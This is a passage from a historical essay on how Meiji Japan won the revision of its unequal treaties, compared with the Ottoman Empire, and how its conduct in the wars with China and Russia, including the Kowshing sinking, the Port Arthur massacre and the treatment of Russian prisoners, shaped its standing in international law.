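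The *Normanton* case strengthened the demand to end consular jurisdiction, but it did not make foreign judges more acceptable. When the terms of Inoue's plan became known in 1887, Boissonade warned the government that they were worse than the existing treaties. Those treaties left Japanese defendants to Japanese judges, but under the plan a Japanese defendant sued by a foreigner could face a majority of foreign judges in a Japanese court, under codes that foreign governments had inspected. The agriculture minister, Tani Tateki, resigned in protest. Inoue suspended the conference in July and left office in September. In December, after months of agitation over the treaties and other grievances, the government expelled about 570 activists from Tokyo.

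Egypt's later history suggests that Inoue's critics were right. Todd writes that Egypt's mixed courts, where foreign judges held the majority, successfully resisted the government's attempts to regulate them and kept jurisdiction over most of the country's economic life until 1949. Under Inoue's terms, Japan might have ended consular jurisdiction ten years sooner and then spent decades trying to remove the foreign judges.

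Okuma Shigenobu became foreign minister in February 1888 and approached the powers one at a time. Mexico, which had no subjects living in Japan, signed first, in November 1888. It gave up extraterritoriality, and in exchange Mexicans could live and trade in the interior. Britain and France claimed the same access under their most-favoured-nation clauses without offering to give up their courts. In 1889 Okuma reached agreements with the United States, Germany and Russia. He had reduced the role of foreign judges to sitting on the highest court in cases with foreign defendants.

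Okuma's opponents still objected, and they could now cite the constitution that the emperor had granted on 11 February 1889. It opened public office to Japanese subjects, so appointing foreigners as judges looked unconstitutional. On 18 October 1889 a member of a nationalist society threw a bomb at Okuma's carriage outside the foreign ministry. Okuma lost a leg and left office, the prime minister resigned, and the government stopped the negotiations.

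### The treaty of 16 July 1894

After 1889 no Japanese minister could accept foreign judges. Okuma's successor, Aoki Shuzo, asked Britain for a treaty without them and nearly got one. Then, on 11 May 1891, a policeman at Otsu slashed the visiting heir to the Russian throne, the future Nicholas II, with a sabre, and Aoki resigned.

The trial that followed did more for the reputation of Japanese justice than any code. The government feared Russia and wanted the policeman executed under the article that protected the Japanese imperial family. The judges held that the article did not cover foreign princes and sentenced him to life imprisonment, the maximum sentence for attempted murder. Stanley had doubted in 1868 that Egyptian judges would rule against their own government. Japanese judges had now done so in a case that ministers thought might lead to war.

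Boissonade drafted most of the civil code on French lines, and the government published it in 1890 to take effect in 1893. But critics thought its family law would destroy loyalty and filial duty, and many lawyers trained in English law also opposed it. In 1892 the Diet, the new parliament, voted to postpone it, along with most of the commercial code. A new commission started again, drawing more on German law. The Japanese had therefore rejected a complete Western civil code, partly because it was too Western, just before they obtained their treaty.

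Mutsu Munemitsu, foreign minister from 1892, had signed the Mexican treaty as envoy in Washington. He sent Aoki to negotiate in London. In Tokyo the opposition wanted the government to enforce the existing treaties strictly, which would have made life in Japan unpleasant for foreigners, and some called for denouncing them outright. The government dissolved the lower house twice in six months to keep the talks going. On 14 July 1894, a day after the negotiators settled the text, Britain delayed signing because of a report that Japan's envoy in Korea had demanded the dismissal of a British naval instructor there. Mutsu sent assurances, and Aoki and the British foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, signed on 16 July. Fighting in Japan's war with China began nine days later.

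The Anglo-Japanese treaty of 1894 could not take effect for at least five years. British consular courts would then finish their pending cases and close, and Japanese judges alone would try British subjects under Japanese law. British subjects could travel, live and trade anywhere in Japan, though they still could not own land. The foreign settlements would become part of the surrounding Japanese towns. Japan could raise many of its duties, but a separate schedule fixed the rates on the main British goods, mostly at 10 per cent or less. The treaty would last twelve years from the day it came into force, so Japan had to wait until 1911 for tariff autonomy.

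In a note of the same date, the Japanese government promised not to bring the treaty into force until the suspended parts of its codes were in operation. Britain had therefore agreed to the treaty before the codes were fully in operation, but it had not given up its condition. Japan kept its promise, bringing the new civil code into force in July 1898 and the new commercial code in June 1899.

The five-year delay also gave Japan time to get round the most-favoured-nation clause by signing similar treaties with the other powers, ending with Austria-Hungary in December 1897. The British treaty came into force on 17 July 1899, and the last consular courts closed within weeks.

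Foreigners kept some privileges. The new treaties confirmed the perpetual leases on which they held land in the old settlements. When Japan taxed the houses on this land, Britain, France and Germany objected, and in 1905 an arbitral tribunal at The Hague ruled against Japan. In 1911 new commercial treaties gave Japan control of its tariff, although it agreed to keep lower rates on some British textiles and iron goods.

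### Why only Japan obtained revision

| | Ottoman Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Penal code on a French model | 1858 | 1882 |
| Commercial code | 1850 | Partly 1893, fully 1899 |
| Civil code | Mecelle, 1869–76, without family law or inheritance | 1898 |
| Code of civil procedure | 1879 | 1891 |
| Constitution | 1876, suspended in 1878 | 1889 |
| End of consular courts | 1923 | 1899 |

The courts may help explain the result, but the completeness of the codes does not. In July 1894 the Ottoman Empire had penal, commercial and civil codes in force, while Japan had no civil code in force and only part of a commercial one. Berchtold (2011), in *Schattenboxen*, summarises Kayaoglu as arguing that a state needed codes, courts that covered its whole territory, and a clear order of appeal from lower to higher courts. Berchtold agrees that Japan fits this scheme best. Japan had one set of courts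 for everyone, whereas in the Ottoman Empire religious courts and consuls judged cases alongside the *nizamiye* courts. The sultan had also suspended his constitution and governed without a parliament, so the old doubt about judges under a despot still applied.

Religious law also counted against the Ottomans, more than its practical importance justified. The Mecelle had the form of a European code, but its content was Islamic, and it won the Ottomans little credit in Europe. In the early twentieth century Lord Cromer, who had effectively governed Egypt for Britain, was still mocking the "sophisms" of Muslims who tried to reconcile sacred law with modern practice. Yet a British merchant's dispute over a cargo came under a commercial code taken from France. The objection to religious law was strongest for marriage and inheritance, where the parties could have left foreigners under their own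 national law. They agreed to a similar arrangement in 1923.

Foreign concern for the empire's Christian subjects was a greater obstacle. European governments claimed an interest in how the sultan treated them, and had turned his promises of reform into treaty articles, most recently at Berlin in 1878. This gave them grounds to intervene over a judicial scandal in Anatolia that they did not have over one in Osaka. In the late summer of 1894, weeks after Britain signed its revised treaty with Japan, Ottoman troops and Kurdish irregulars massacred Armenians at Sasun. After that, a British minister would have found it very hard to propose placing British subjects under Ottoman judges. The Iwakura mission had met protests over Japan's persecution of Christians, but the Japanese government took down its public notices against Christianity in 1873 and the issue faded.

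Debt gave foreigners another reason to keep their hold on Ottoman affairs. Blaisdell, in *European Financial Control in the Ottoman Empire*, repeats a story from private informants that a London lender named Palmer brought down a grand vizier who refused to take another loan. The story may not be true, but people in Constantinople found it believable. The empire defaulted in 1875. In December 1881, two months after its circular on the capitulations, it handed the revenues from salt, tobacco, spirits and several other sources to a council of its foreign bondholders. Its financial position left it too weak to defy the embassies. Japan borrowed in London in 1870 and 1873 but took no further foreign loans until after the treaty of 1894.

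A similar number of governments held a veto in both cases. Kayaoglu counts fifteen Western states with jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire, and Japan had treaties with about as many. But Britain did most of the foreign trade in Japan, and once it had signed, the others had little to gain by holding out. Britain had no such lead in Constantinople, where France wanted to keep its privileges and Russia did not want the empire to grow stronger.

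Japan could also bargain with access to its interior. For forty years it kept foreign merchants out, and it would let them in only if they came under Japanese law. The Ottomans had no comparable concession left to offer, because foreigners could already trade throughout the empire and, after 1867, own land there, before the powers had given anything up. This seems the clearest difference in how the two governments negotiated, though the Ottomans needed allies and loans and may have had little choice.

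British strategic interests only partly explain why Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan but kept them in the Ottoman Empire. Britain needed the Ottoman Empire more in 1856 than it needed Japan in 1894. By 1894 Russia was building a railway across Siberia, which gave Britain a reason to want good relations with Japan, but the two countries did not become allies until 1902, and many British observers expected China to win the coming war with Japan. Britain also had less to give up in Japan, where there were only a few thousand Western residents and, by Kayaoglu's count, six British courts in the mid-1880s. It had thirty-two courts in the Ottoman Empire in 1895, and Layard had put the empire's foreign population in 1868 at about 150,000, excluding Egypt.

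## Japan's observance of the laws of war in 1894–95 and 1904–05

When fighting with China began in late July 1894, Japan's revised treaty with Britain was not yet in force, and most of the other powers had yet to sign one. A scandal during the war could endanger treaty revision. Mutsu and Aoki thought the Japanese government and people now had to follow the law of nations so that the remaining negotiations would go smoothly.

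Foreigners could judge a country's conduct in war more easily than most other requirements for admission. A lawyer in London had little idea whether a judge in Osaka was fair, but military attachés and newspaper correspondents travelled with the armies. Many of the rules were also in writing, including the Geneva Convention of 1864, which protected wounded soldiers and the people who treated them. Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and “Civilization”*, adds that positivist jurists no longer asked whether a war was just, only whether a state kept the rules while fighting it. Japan could therefore go to war to push China out of Korea and still gain credit for the way it fought. Fukuzawa Yukichi, the best-known Japanese advocate of Western learning, called it a war "between civilization and barbarism".

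Japan had joined the Geneva Convention in 1886, and China had not. The Japanese Red Cross Society, founded under that name in 1887 with the imperial family as its patrons, treated wounded Chinese prisoners as well as Japanese soldiers. On 1 August 1894, after the Japanese navy had already sunk a British ship, the emperor declared war and promised that Japan would observe international law.

### The sinking of the *Kowshing*

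On 25 July 1894 the Japanese cruiser *Naniwa* stopped the *Kowshing*, a British steamship that China had hired to carry about 1,100 soldiers to Korea. The soldiers would not let the British captain obey Japanese orders, and the *Naniwa* sank the ship. The Japanese rescued the captain but fired on Chinese soldiers in the water. *The Sinking of the S.S. Kowshing* (Howland, 2008) cites a Chinese official report that foreign warships rescued 252 people.

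The British minister in China condemned the "outrageous illegality" of the attack, and the British government's lawyers thought Japan owed compensation. Japan had not declared war, and the ship belonged to a neutral country. Mutsu and Aoki expressed great regret and promised full reparation if an inquiry found Japan at fault. *Master Practitioner of International Law* (Miyazaki, 2022) uses Japanese and British archives to trace what happened next. Mutsu sent Suematsu Kencho, the head of the government's legislative bureau, to question the survivors. When they told him that the Chinese troops had overruled the captain, Suematsu noted that this was "convenient" for Japan.

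On 7 August Alexander von Siebold, a German in Japanese service, put the Japanese case to Francis Bertie of the British Foreign Office. He began by arguing that modern authorities, especially the English ones, did not require a declaration of war and that a clear warning was enough. Japan had told China, through the British minister, that it would treat any further dispatch of troops to Korea as a hostile act, and China had sent them anyway. Siebold pointed out that the French note that opened the war of 1870 with Prussia had been vaguer than Japan's warning.

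If a war existed, Japan could stop even a neutral ship carrying enemy soldiers and ammunition. Siebold argued that once the soldiers had made the captain their prisoner, the *Kowshing* was British only in its flag. The *Naniwa* had faced a ship held by an armed enemy who refused to surrender, and could use force against it.

By then, two of the most respected British jurists had said much the same in letters to *The Times*. John Westlake of Cambridge called starting a war without a declaration "a bad habit", but said states had done it for centuries. T. E. Holland of Oxford regarded the ship as part of a hostile expedition, which the Japanese could use any necessary force to stop. Japanese diplomats were paying for friendly newspaper coverage at the time, though Miyazaki finds no sign that they paid the professors. Later in August, a British naval court at Shanghai accepted the Japanese argument,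 and the British admiral on the China station advised his government not to hold Japan responsible.

The argument was good law for its time, but it depended on a one-sided record. Suematsu's report used the evidence of the Japanese captain, the British captain and a German passenger, but not that of the Chinese survivors. Japan's own lawyers later disagreed about whether the war had begun two days before the sinking or only a few hours before. Nothing in the argument justified shooting at men in the water, and Holland expressly left it to others to judge the Japanese commander by the rules of humanity.

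The ship's owners still sought compensation. Howland finds that the Foreign Office went against the legal experts and held China liable, mainly to support British commerce and encourage Japan's position in East Asia. Luo Fenglu, the Chinese minister in London, cited British prize-court judgments to contest the claim. He also cited the case of the *Tatsuta*, a warship built in Britain for Japan, which the British had detained under the rules of neutrality during the same war. China, whose soldiers had drowned, paid for the ship in 1903.

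### Port Arthur

Alarmed by the *Kowshing* affair, the Japanese government gave its officers manuals on the laws of war, one of them by Ariga Nagao, a jurist who had studied in Germany and Austria. It then attached Ariga to the army as a legal adviser and another jurist, Takahashi Sakue, to the fleet.

Ariga was with the Second Army when it took Port Arthur, a Chinese naval base in southern Manchuria, on 21 November 1894. On the way in, Japanese troops found the mutilated bodies of captured comrades. Over the next few days they killed most of the Chinese they could find in the town. Miyazaki puts the dead at more than 1,500. Ariga estimated that there were about 2,000 bodies in the streets and accepted that some 500 were non-combatants, but he insisted that nearly all were grown men and that he had seen only two dead women. Holland, who worked from other reports, wrote that the killing of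 women and children went on "in cold blood" for four days after the first. He had heard that only thirty-six Chinese were left alive in the town, spared to bury the others, and that each had a slip of paper in his cap saying he was not to be killed.

The foreign press was slow to notice the Port Arthur massacre. On 26 November 1894 *The Times* gave it a single sentence. In December the American reporter James Creelman published an eyewitness account in the *New York World*, other correspondents followed, and the killings became an international scandal. The timing was bad for Japan because its new treaty with the United States, which would end American consular jurisdiction, was still pending, and the *World* argued that Japan did not deserve the treaty.

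Mutsu telegraphed a defence to the *World* and to Japan's ministers abroad. He said that the civilians had left before the battle and that the dead were soldiers who had put on civilian clothes, most with part of a uniform underneath. He said that the sight of the mutilated Japanese prisoners had provoked the troops. He also said that the army had taken about 355 Chinese prisoners at Port Arthur and was treating them kindly. Lai reports that Japan also paid newspapers. Many foreigners came to think that Creelman had exaggerated and that European armies had done similar things, and the United States ratified its treaty with Japan.

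A soldier who hides his uniform loses some of the law's protection, and Holland was prepared to excuse much of what happened in the first hours. But Mutsu's explanation hardly covers the following days, when the battle was over. Ariga, the army's legal adviser, seems to have known this. He had been there and could not stop the killing. The army admitted to headquarters that civilians had died in the fighting and that troops had killed captives afterwards, and it offered excuses for both. Ariga wrote in his book that these excuses were untenable in international law.

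### Books for European jurists

Ariga published that book in French in 1896. It described how Japan had met each rule of land warfare, and covered aid to wounded captives, payment for requisitioned goods, and measures against cholera and smallpox. Paul Fauchille, who ran the leading French journal of international law, wrote the preface. Takahashi's book on the war at sea came out in English in 1899, with a preface by Holland and an introduction by Westlake, who had both read his drafts. Takahashi used Holland's and Westlake's arguments to defend the sinking of the *Kowshing*. He also claimed that the dead at Port Arthur were all combatants apart from a few people hit by stray shots. In support, he cited the English jurist T. J. Lawrence on inhabitants who attack an occupying army, but this did not justify killing people who had attacked no one.

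The foreign jurists accepted the defence of the sinking of the *Kowshing* but rejected the main part of the defence of Japan's conduct at Port Arthur. Holland called the Japanese behaviour there "detestable" but concluded that Japan had otherwise kept the laws of war in a manner worthy of "the most civilized nations of Western Europe". The Japanese government had his lecture translated for its officers. In 1899 Westlake wrote that Japan was passing "from the oriental to the European class". When J. B. Atlay revised W. E. Hall's standard English textbook in 1904, he added that Japan's right to rank with the civilized communities was "now clearly established". He described Port Arthur as a single lapse that the rest of Japan's conduct had led others to condone.

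Miyazaki builds a general argument on these verdicts. She says that about twenty years of complying with international law before 1894 had won Japan ordinary membership of international society but no high rank. To rise further, it had to show that it could repair its record after breaking the rules. She distinguishes two ways of doing this. In forward-looking correction, a state admits the mistake, takes responsibility and behaves differently in future. In backward-looking correction, it argues that the act was lawful all along. Mutsu's first promise of reparation for the *Kowshing*, the manuals and the legal advisers were forward-looking, while Siebold's argument and the later books were backward-looking.

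The distinction is useful and fits the *Kowshing* case well, but it works less well for Port Arthur, where the jurists rejected the claim that the dead were all soldiers. They forgave Japan largely because of its ordinary compliance elsewhere. It had looked after prisoners and the wounded, and at Weihaiwei, a few months later, it let the surrendered garrison go in safety. The change in Hall's textbook is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hall died in 1894, so the 1895 edition could hardly have taken the war into account. By the time of the next edition, the consular courts in Japan had closed and Britain had become Japan's ally.

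Japan's efforts to repair its reputation also met almost no opposition in the languages that European jurists read. Lai finds that China had no professional international lawyers in 1894 and no law school to train them. The reformer Zheng Guanying produced a pamphlet with twelve drawings of the Port Arthur massacre and extracts from the laws of war, but it was in Chinese, and no copy seems to survive. Many university libraries still hold the books by Ariga and Takahashi.

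### Russian prisoners in Japan

Ten years later Japan fought Russia, a European power, under stricter rules. Regulations agreed at The Hague in 1899 required a state to feed its prisoners of war, treat them humanely and keep a record of each one. *Sovereignty and the Laws of War* (Howland, 2011) describes the war of 1904–05 as the first in which both sides had pledged to follow the international laws of war. Japan took more than 70,000 Russian prisoners.

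Maekawa Yūta's *The Actual Conditions of Russian POWs as Seen in “Matsuyama Suiyōkai kiji”* (2025), a study for the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records, looks at how Japan's prisoner-of-war system worked. On 21 February 1904, within two weeks of the first attack, the army set up an information bureau that kept a card on every prisoner. When Japan captured a seventy-year-old Russian soldier, the whole cabinet put its seals to a decision to send him home under the Geneva Convention.

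The first camps were at Matsuyama, on the island of Shikoku, where the army housed prisoners in temples and other existing buildings. By April 1905 they held more than 4,000 men. From November 1904 the interpreters there met every Wednesday afternoon to share what they knew about the prisoners, and their minutes survive. At the first meeting an interpreter named eight heavy drinkers whom other Russian officers considered a disgrace. A later entry describes a prisoner who was learning to help in the sickroom and was delighted when the staff lent him white work clothes.

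Japan also let prisoners who swore an oath walk freely within a set area, although the Hague rules did not require this. The Russians objected because the word for "oath" in the Russian translation, *prisyaga*, had a religious meaning, and they said the Bible forbade its careless use. The camp commander changed the oath to a pledge, but only about a third of the prisoners took it at first. The first free walk took place on 22 April 1905, and most of the officers seem to have enjoyed it. Some complained afterwards that they had less time outside than before they signed. A photograph shows Russian officers riding bicycles in a local park.

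These minutes are Japanese records, and the prisoners' complaints reached them through the camp's interpreters. But the interpreters did write the complaints down, and they were reporting to an office in Tokyo, not to foreign readers. The Russian general who came to collect the prisoners thanked the Japanese foreign minister for their "kind and considerate reception", and the head of Russia's prisoner bureau also sent thanks. The cemetery at Matsuyama holds ninety-eight Russians, including a naval captain, Vasily Boysman. The camp staff kept a daily record of the last days of his illness.

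Takahashi also wrote a book about this war, *International Law Applied to the Russo-Japanese War* (1908). It has tables of the prisoners' illnesses, their offences and punishments, the money they received, and the number to whom Japan gave artificial limbs and eyes. Takahashi was not a neutral observer, since he had advised the foreign ministry during the war and described himself as one of the "seven advocates for war", a group of professors who had urged the government to fight.

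### An undeclared war on neutral ground

Japan broke off relations with Russia on 6 February 1904. On the night of 8 February its destroyers attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, which Russia by then leased from China. Japan declared war on 10 February. Russia protested that the attack was treacherous, and Japan's lawyers replied much as they had over the *Kowshing*. Takahashi traced declarations of war from the Greeks and Romans to 1657, when a Swedish herald carried one to Copenhagen. He wrote that states had almost entirely given up the practice by the early eighteenth century. Many jurists on the Continent still thought a declaration necessary, while many in Britain and the United States did not.

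Takahashi was probably right about the law. The Russians may not even have been taken unawares, according to two recent studies of military intelligence that Howland cites. But the dispute showed how little the existing law required, and in 1907 the second Hague peace conference adopted a convention on the opening of hostilities. States agreed not to start fighting without "previous and explicit warning", either a declaration of war with reasons or an ultimatum. They also had to notify neutral countries, and the state of war would not affect a neutral until it had received the notice or clearly knew of the war anyway. A rule like that would have strengthened the British case over the *Kowshing*. However, the convention set no minimum interval between warning and attack, so a state could still declare war minutes before attacking.

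Japan's treatment of neutral countries was harder to defend. Korea had declared its neutrality in January 1904. In February Japan landed troops at Chemulpo, now Incheon, and sent them on to Seoul, and its warships fought two Russian ships just outside the harbour. British, French and Italian warships took the Russian crews aboard, and nobody was sure whether those countries had to hand the men over to Japan. China was also neutral, although Russia and Japan fought most of the land war on its territory in Manchuria. In August a Russian destroyer, the *Reshitel'nyi*, took refuge in the Chinese port of Chefoo, where the Chinese began to disarm it. Japanese sailors boarded it in the harbour at night and towed it away. Howland finds that hardly any foreign jurists except the American Edwin Maxey supported Japan's seizure of the destroyer.

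The conference of 1907 dealt with each of these problems. It declared neutral territory inviolable and forbade countries at war to move troops across it. A neutral warship that picked up shipwrecked sailors had to make sure they did not fight again in the same war. The conference also banned captures in neutral waters and required the captor to release any ship taken there if the neutral government demanded it, which would have entitled China to the release of the *Reshitel'nyi*. None of this helped Korea, which had no seat at the conference because Japan had by then taken control of its foreign relations.

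Japan kept the standing it had won despite its breaches of neutrality. These breaches seem to have mattered less than its care of Russian prisoners, perhaps because Japan had violated the neutrality of countries that Europeans did not treat as equals either.

### Whom the rules protected

Much of Japan's good conduct was for show, and its leaders did little to hide this. Kosuge (2003), in *The “non-religious” red cross emblem and Japan*, compares the origins of the Red Cross movement in Japan and the West. Public anger at the neglect of wounded soldiers helped to create the national societies in Western countries. In Japan, she argues, the knowledge that Westerners were watching did more to create the society than any pressure from soldiers' families. The Japanese society presented itself at home chiefly as a way to serve the emperor and his troops.

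Whatever Japan's motives, Russian amputees benefited from the wooden legs it gave them. The presence of foreign observers doesn't fully explain Japan's conduct either. Attachés and correspondents were in Port Arthur in November 1894 and did not prevent the massacre, while at Weihaiwei the army released several thousand Chinese soldiers. The law could protect Chinese people, but much less dependably than it protected Russians. Chinese people died in the sea beside the *Kowshing* and in the streets of Port Arthur, and in both cases the jurists whose opinion mattered to Japan found a way to acquit or forgive it. Japan learned that its reputation could recover from killing Chinese people if the rest of its record was good and its lawyers defended it well in writing.

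Japan treated its prisoners leniently again in the First World War. Kosuge dates the change in the army's attitude to about the end of that war, when officers came to think that kindness to enemy prisoners would demoralize their own men. At Geneva in 1929 the Japanese delegates complained that a draft convention on prisoners was too lenient. After the fighting in Manchuria in 1931 and at Shanghai, a member of the Japanese Red Cross's steering committee remarked uneasily that there had been no prisoners of war. Once full-scale war with China began in 1937, the army told its troops there that they need not follow the laws of war to the letter. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States without the warning that the 1907 convention required. The following year the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, warned against "mistaken humanitarianism" towards Allied prisoners, a phrase Japanese critics had already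 used for the good treatment of the Russians in 1904–05. Many of the Allied prisoners went hungry and suffered beatings and forced labour.

The good treatment of prisoners at Matsuyama was genuine. Abandoning it took a generation, and Japanese officers and ideologues had to argue against a practice that many people remembered with pride. But Japan had adopted the laws of war largely to win equal treaties, which it had held for decades by the 1930s. By then, good treatment of prisoners conflicted with what the army wanted from its own soldiers, and few people in power had another reason to defend it.

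## Japan's army, its alliance with Britain and the defeat of Russia

Japan's legal advisers and prisoner-of-war camps would have brought it little credit if it had lost its wars. In early 1871 the government in Tokyo had hardly any troops of its own and relied on those of the feudal domains. In 1905 it defeated Russia, which had the largest army in Europe.

### Building an army

The Japanese government began building its army in 1871 by forming an Imperial Guard with French advice. Smith (1976) thinks the Guard enabled the government to abolish the domains later that year. The government introduced conscription in January 1873. Young men had to serve for three years, but heirs and heads of households were exempt, and rich men could pay to avoid service. The proclamation used the phrase "blood tax", and some farmers who took it literally rioted.

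The new army's great test was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, when about 40,000 men, many of them former samurai, rose against the government. The government's army numbered more than 52,000, of whom over 6,200 died, according to *War and Armament Expenditures of Japan* (Ono 1922), an official study based on the state's accounts. The army won in eight months, but the men it had hurriedly recruited to fill gaps fought badly, and its brass muzzle-loading guns were not much use. In response, it lengthened reserve service, added artillery and set up a staff college.

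French officers trained Japan's army in the 1870s. From 1885 a Prussian major, Jakob Meckel, taught at the staff college, and the army moved to German methods. The navy learned from the British, who sent a mission to its academy in 1873. Making weapons was harder than learning drill. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Osaka arsenal began casting bronze guns by an Italian method in 1879 because Japan had no steel industry, and the country had to import better guns, made of steel, from Krupp in Germany.

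Many foreigners still expected China to win in 1894. In *Asia's Hope and Pacific Peril*, a study of the American press, Pennanen finds many articles in *The New York Times* predicting that China's numbers would decide the war. Japan sent 170,000 soldiers overseas and won every major battle. Ono was wrong to write later that Japan had been unable to get an equal treaty before this victory, since the British treaty came first. The victory did change Japan's reputation. The American navy secretary, Hilary Herbert, wrote that Japan had "leaped, almost at one bound" into the company of the great nations.

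### The intervention of 1895

Under the Treaty of Shimonoseki, signed on 17 April 1895, China ceded Taiwan, the Pescadores Islands and the Liaodong peninsula, which included Port Arthur, to Japan. On 23 April Russia, Germany and France advised Japan to give the peninsula back. They said Japanese possession of it would threaten Peking and make Korea's independence an illusion. Russia also wanted an ice-free port.

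Japan asked Britain for help but did not get it, and on 5 May it gave way. A cable from St Petersburg, printed in New Zealand in the Feilding Star's *The Japan-China Treaty*, reported that Japan had yielded only when Russia ordered 100,000 troops to mobilise. That may be Russian boasting, but Japan could not have fought three European navies with most of its army in China. In November it accepted 30 million taels of silver in exchange for the peninsula, on top of the 200 million that China already owed it.

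Miyazaki cites this Triple Intervention as evidence that high status did not protect Japan from discrimination. The case is less clear than it looks, because the great powers sometimes made one another revise peace terms too, as they had made Russia do in 1878. But Russia took part in the congress that revised its treaty, while Japan received "advice" backed by warships. In March 1898 Russia itself leased the southern part of the peninsula, including Port Arthur.

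Ono concluded that Japan could not keep what it won without being better prepared for war. An indemnity from China paid for much of the preparation. Nagaoka (1981), in *Indemnity Consideration in Japanese Financial Policy After Sino-Japanese War of 1894-95*, puts the indemnity, with the returns from investing it, at about 364.5 million yen, roughly three times Japan's annual budget. The government spent 196 million yen of this on expanding the army and navy, which covered more than 60 per cent of the cost. Another 79 million went towards the cost of the war, and 30 million into a reserve for replacing warships. Some politicians had wanted to spend the money on universities and a world exposition, and 10 million yen went into a fund for education.

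The indemnity also helped Japan borrow abroad. China paid it in sterling in London, which allowed Japan to adopt the gold standard in 1897. Foreign lenders no longer had to worry about being repaid in silver, which had been losing value for years.

Ono's figures show how far the expansion had gone by the time Japan fought Russia:

| | Before the war with China | Before the war with Russia |
|---|---|---|
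| Army in peacetime | 73,000 men | 170,000 men |
| Army in wartime | 274,000 men | 600,000 men |
| Fleet | About 62,000 tons (ships used in the war) | About 279,000 tons |
| Yearly army and navy spending | 23.7 million yen (1893) | 85.8 million yen (1903) |

Spending had peaked in 1899 at about 117 million yen, nearly five times the level of 1893, although the yen had lost about a fifth of its value against sterling. Much of this money went abroad. British yards built all six of the navy's first-class battleships, and its eight armoured cruisers came from Britain, Germany, France and Italy.

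### The alliance with Britain

In 1900 the anti-foreign Boxer movement besieged the legations in Peking, giving Japan a chance to use its army beside European ones. Ono puts the Japanese contribution at 13,000 men and compares the occasion to "a competitive military exhibition". The Japanese contingent was the largest in the force that relieved the legations in August. Russia used the crisis to occupy Manchuria and was slow to leave.

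Japan could bargain with Russia, leaving Manchuria to the Russians in return for freedom to act in Korea, or it could find an ally against them. Ito Hirobumi, the former prime minister, favoured a bargain and discussed one in St Petersburg in late 1901, but the government chose an alliance with Britain. On 30 January 1902 Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, and Hayashi Tadasu, the Japanese minister in London, signed a five-year treaty of alliance.

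The alliance committed Britain and Japan to fight together only in limited circumstances. Each government recognised the other's interests in China, and Britain also recognised Japan's special interests in Korea. If one of them went to war with a single power over these interests, the other would stay neutral and try to keep third parties out. If a second power joined the enemy, the ally had to join the war.

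In 1895 Japan had faced Russia, Russia's ally France, and Germany together. Under the 1902 alliance, if France or Germany joined Russia in a war against Japan, they would also have to fight Britain and its navy. Britain did not promise to join a war between Japan and Russia alone, but Japan only needed Britain to keep other countries out.

The alliance gave Britain help at sea. Britain was fighting an expensive war in South Africa and did not want to keep enough battleships in East Asia to match the French and Russian squadrons there. With Japanese naval support, it could keep more of its ships nearer home. In secret notes, the two governments agreed that their navies would work together in peacetime and use each other's docks and coal. Britain also gained a partner that might hold back Russia in China without British soldiers.

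For Japan, the treaty was also a sign of status, because a European great power had made a reciprocal military commitment to an Asian state. The guarantee the Ottomans received in 1856 was one-sided, but Japan had a modern fleet in the Pacific that Britain wanted as an ally.

### The war with Russia

Talks between Japan and Russia over Korea and Manchuria dragged on through the second half of 1903. Japan had reason not to wait, because Russia was finishing its railway across Siberia and could send more troops every month. Britain stayed neutral, but it helped Japan before the war began by buying two battleships, built in British yards for Chile, that Russia might otherwise have acquired.

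After Japan opened the war by attacking Port Arthur in February 1904, its armies landed in Korea and Manchuria, and one under General Nogi Maresuke besieged the port. Nogi sent infantry against concrete forts and machine guns, and close to 60,000 of his men were killed or wounded. In early December his troops captured a hill that overlooked the harbour. Observers there directed fire from heavy howitzers onto the trapped Russian ships, and the garrison surrendered on 2 January 1905.

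Nogi's army then marched north to join the others at Mukden (now Shenyang), where more than half a million men fought from late February to 10 March. Japan took the city, suffering about 70,000 casualties. Russia lost more men, including some 20,000 taken prisoner, but most of its army escaped up the railway, where reinforcements were arriving.

The naval war ended more decisively. In October 1904 Russia had sent its Baltic fleet on a voyage of about 18,000 nautical miles to East Asia. Britain refused to let it take on coal at British ports. France let it shelter in French colonies, but Japan and Britain pressed the French to move it on. Admiral Togo Heihachiro met the fleet in the strait of Tsushima, between Korea and Japan, on 27 May 1905. By the next day six of its eight battleships had sunk and the other two had surrendered, while Togo had lost three torpedo boats.

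After Tsushima, Russia could not threaten Japan by sea, but it could keep fighting in Manchuria, and Japan was running out of money. 1914-1918-online's *War Finance Japan* puts the cost of the war at 1,826 million yen, almost eight times that of the war with China and more than twenty times what Japan had spent on its army and navy in 1903. Bonds paid for 82.4 per cent of it. Ogawa's *Expenditures of the Russo-Japanese War* shows that the government accepted lower prices as it kept borrowing from the Japanese public, selling its first issue of short-term bonds at 95 yen per 100 and the last two at 90. More than half the borrowed money came from abroad, mostly through banks in London and New York. The New York banker Jacob Schiff, one of the chief lenders, hated the tsar's government for its treatment of Jews.

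*War and the Finance Domain* (2021), an academic's post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, attributes Japan's concessions at the peace talks to its finances. The army also wanted peace because it had lost too many trained officers to follow the Russians north, and its chiefs told the cabinet so within weeks of the Battle of Mukden. Japan might have got worse terms if Russia had not also faced strikes and mutinies at home.

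President Theodore Roosevelt brought the two sides together at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, in August. Japan asked for an indemnity and all of Sakhalin. The Russian delegate, Sergei Witte, refused to pay anything, and Japan settled for the southern half of the island. Under the treaty of 5 September, Russia accepted Japan's predominance in Korea and handed over its lease on Port Arthur and the surrounding territory, with the railway north as far as Changchun. This gave Japan control, on lease from China, of the tip of the Liaodong peninsula, which it had been forced to give up in 1895.

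Many Japanese thought their diplomats had thrown away the victory by accepting peace without an indemnity. They had heard about Mukden and Tsushima but not about the shortage of officers, and China had paid an indemnity after its defeat in 1895. On the day the treaty was signed, crowds in Tokyo burned police posts, and the government imposed martial law. The war left Japan with a large foreign debt and no indemnity to pay it from.

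### Embassies and exclusion

By custom, the great powers exchanged ambassadors with one another and sent ministers, who ranked lower, to most other states. Miyazaki cites Edward VII's letter of credence to the Meiji emperor, dated 1 November 1905, as a mark of Japan's rise. Britain turned its Tokyo legation into an embassy, and Japan did the same with its legation in London. The other great powers had done likewise by 1908. The emperor received the Order of the Garter in 1906.

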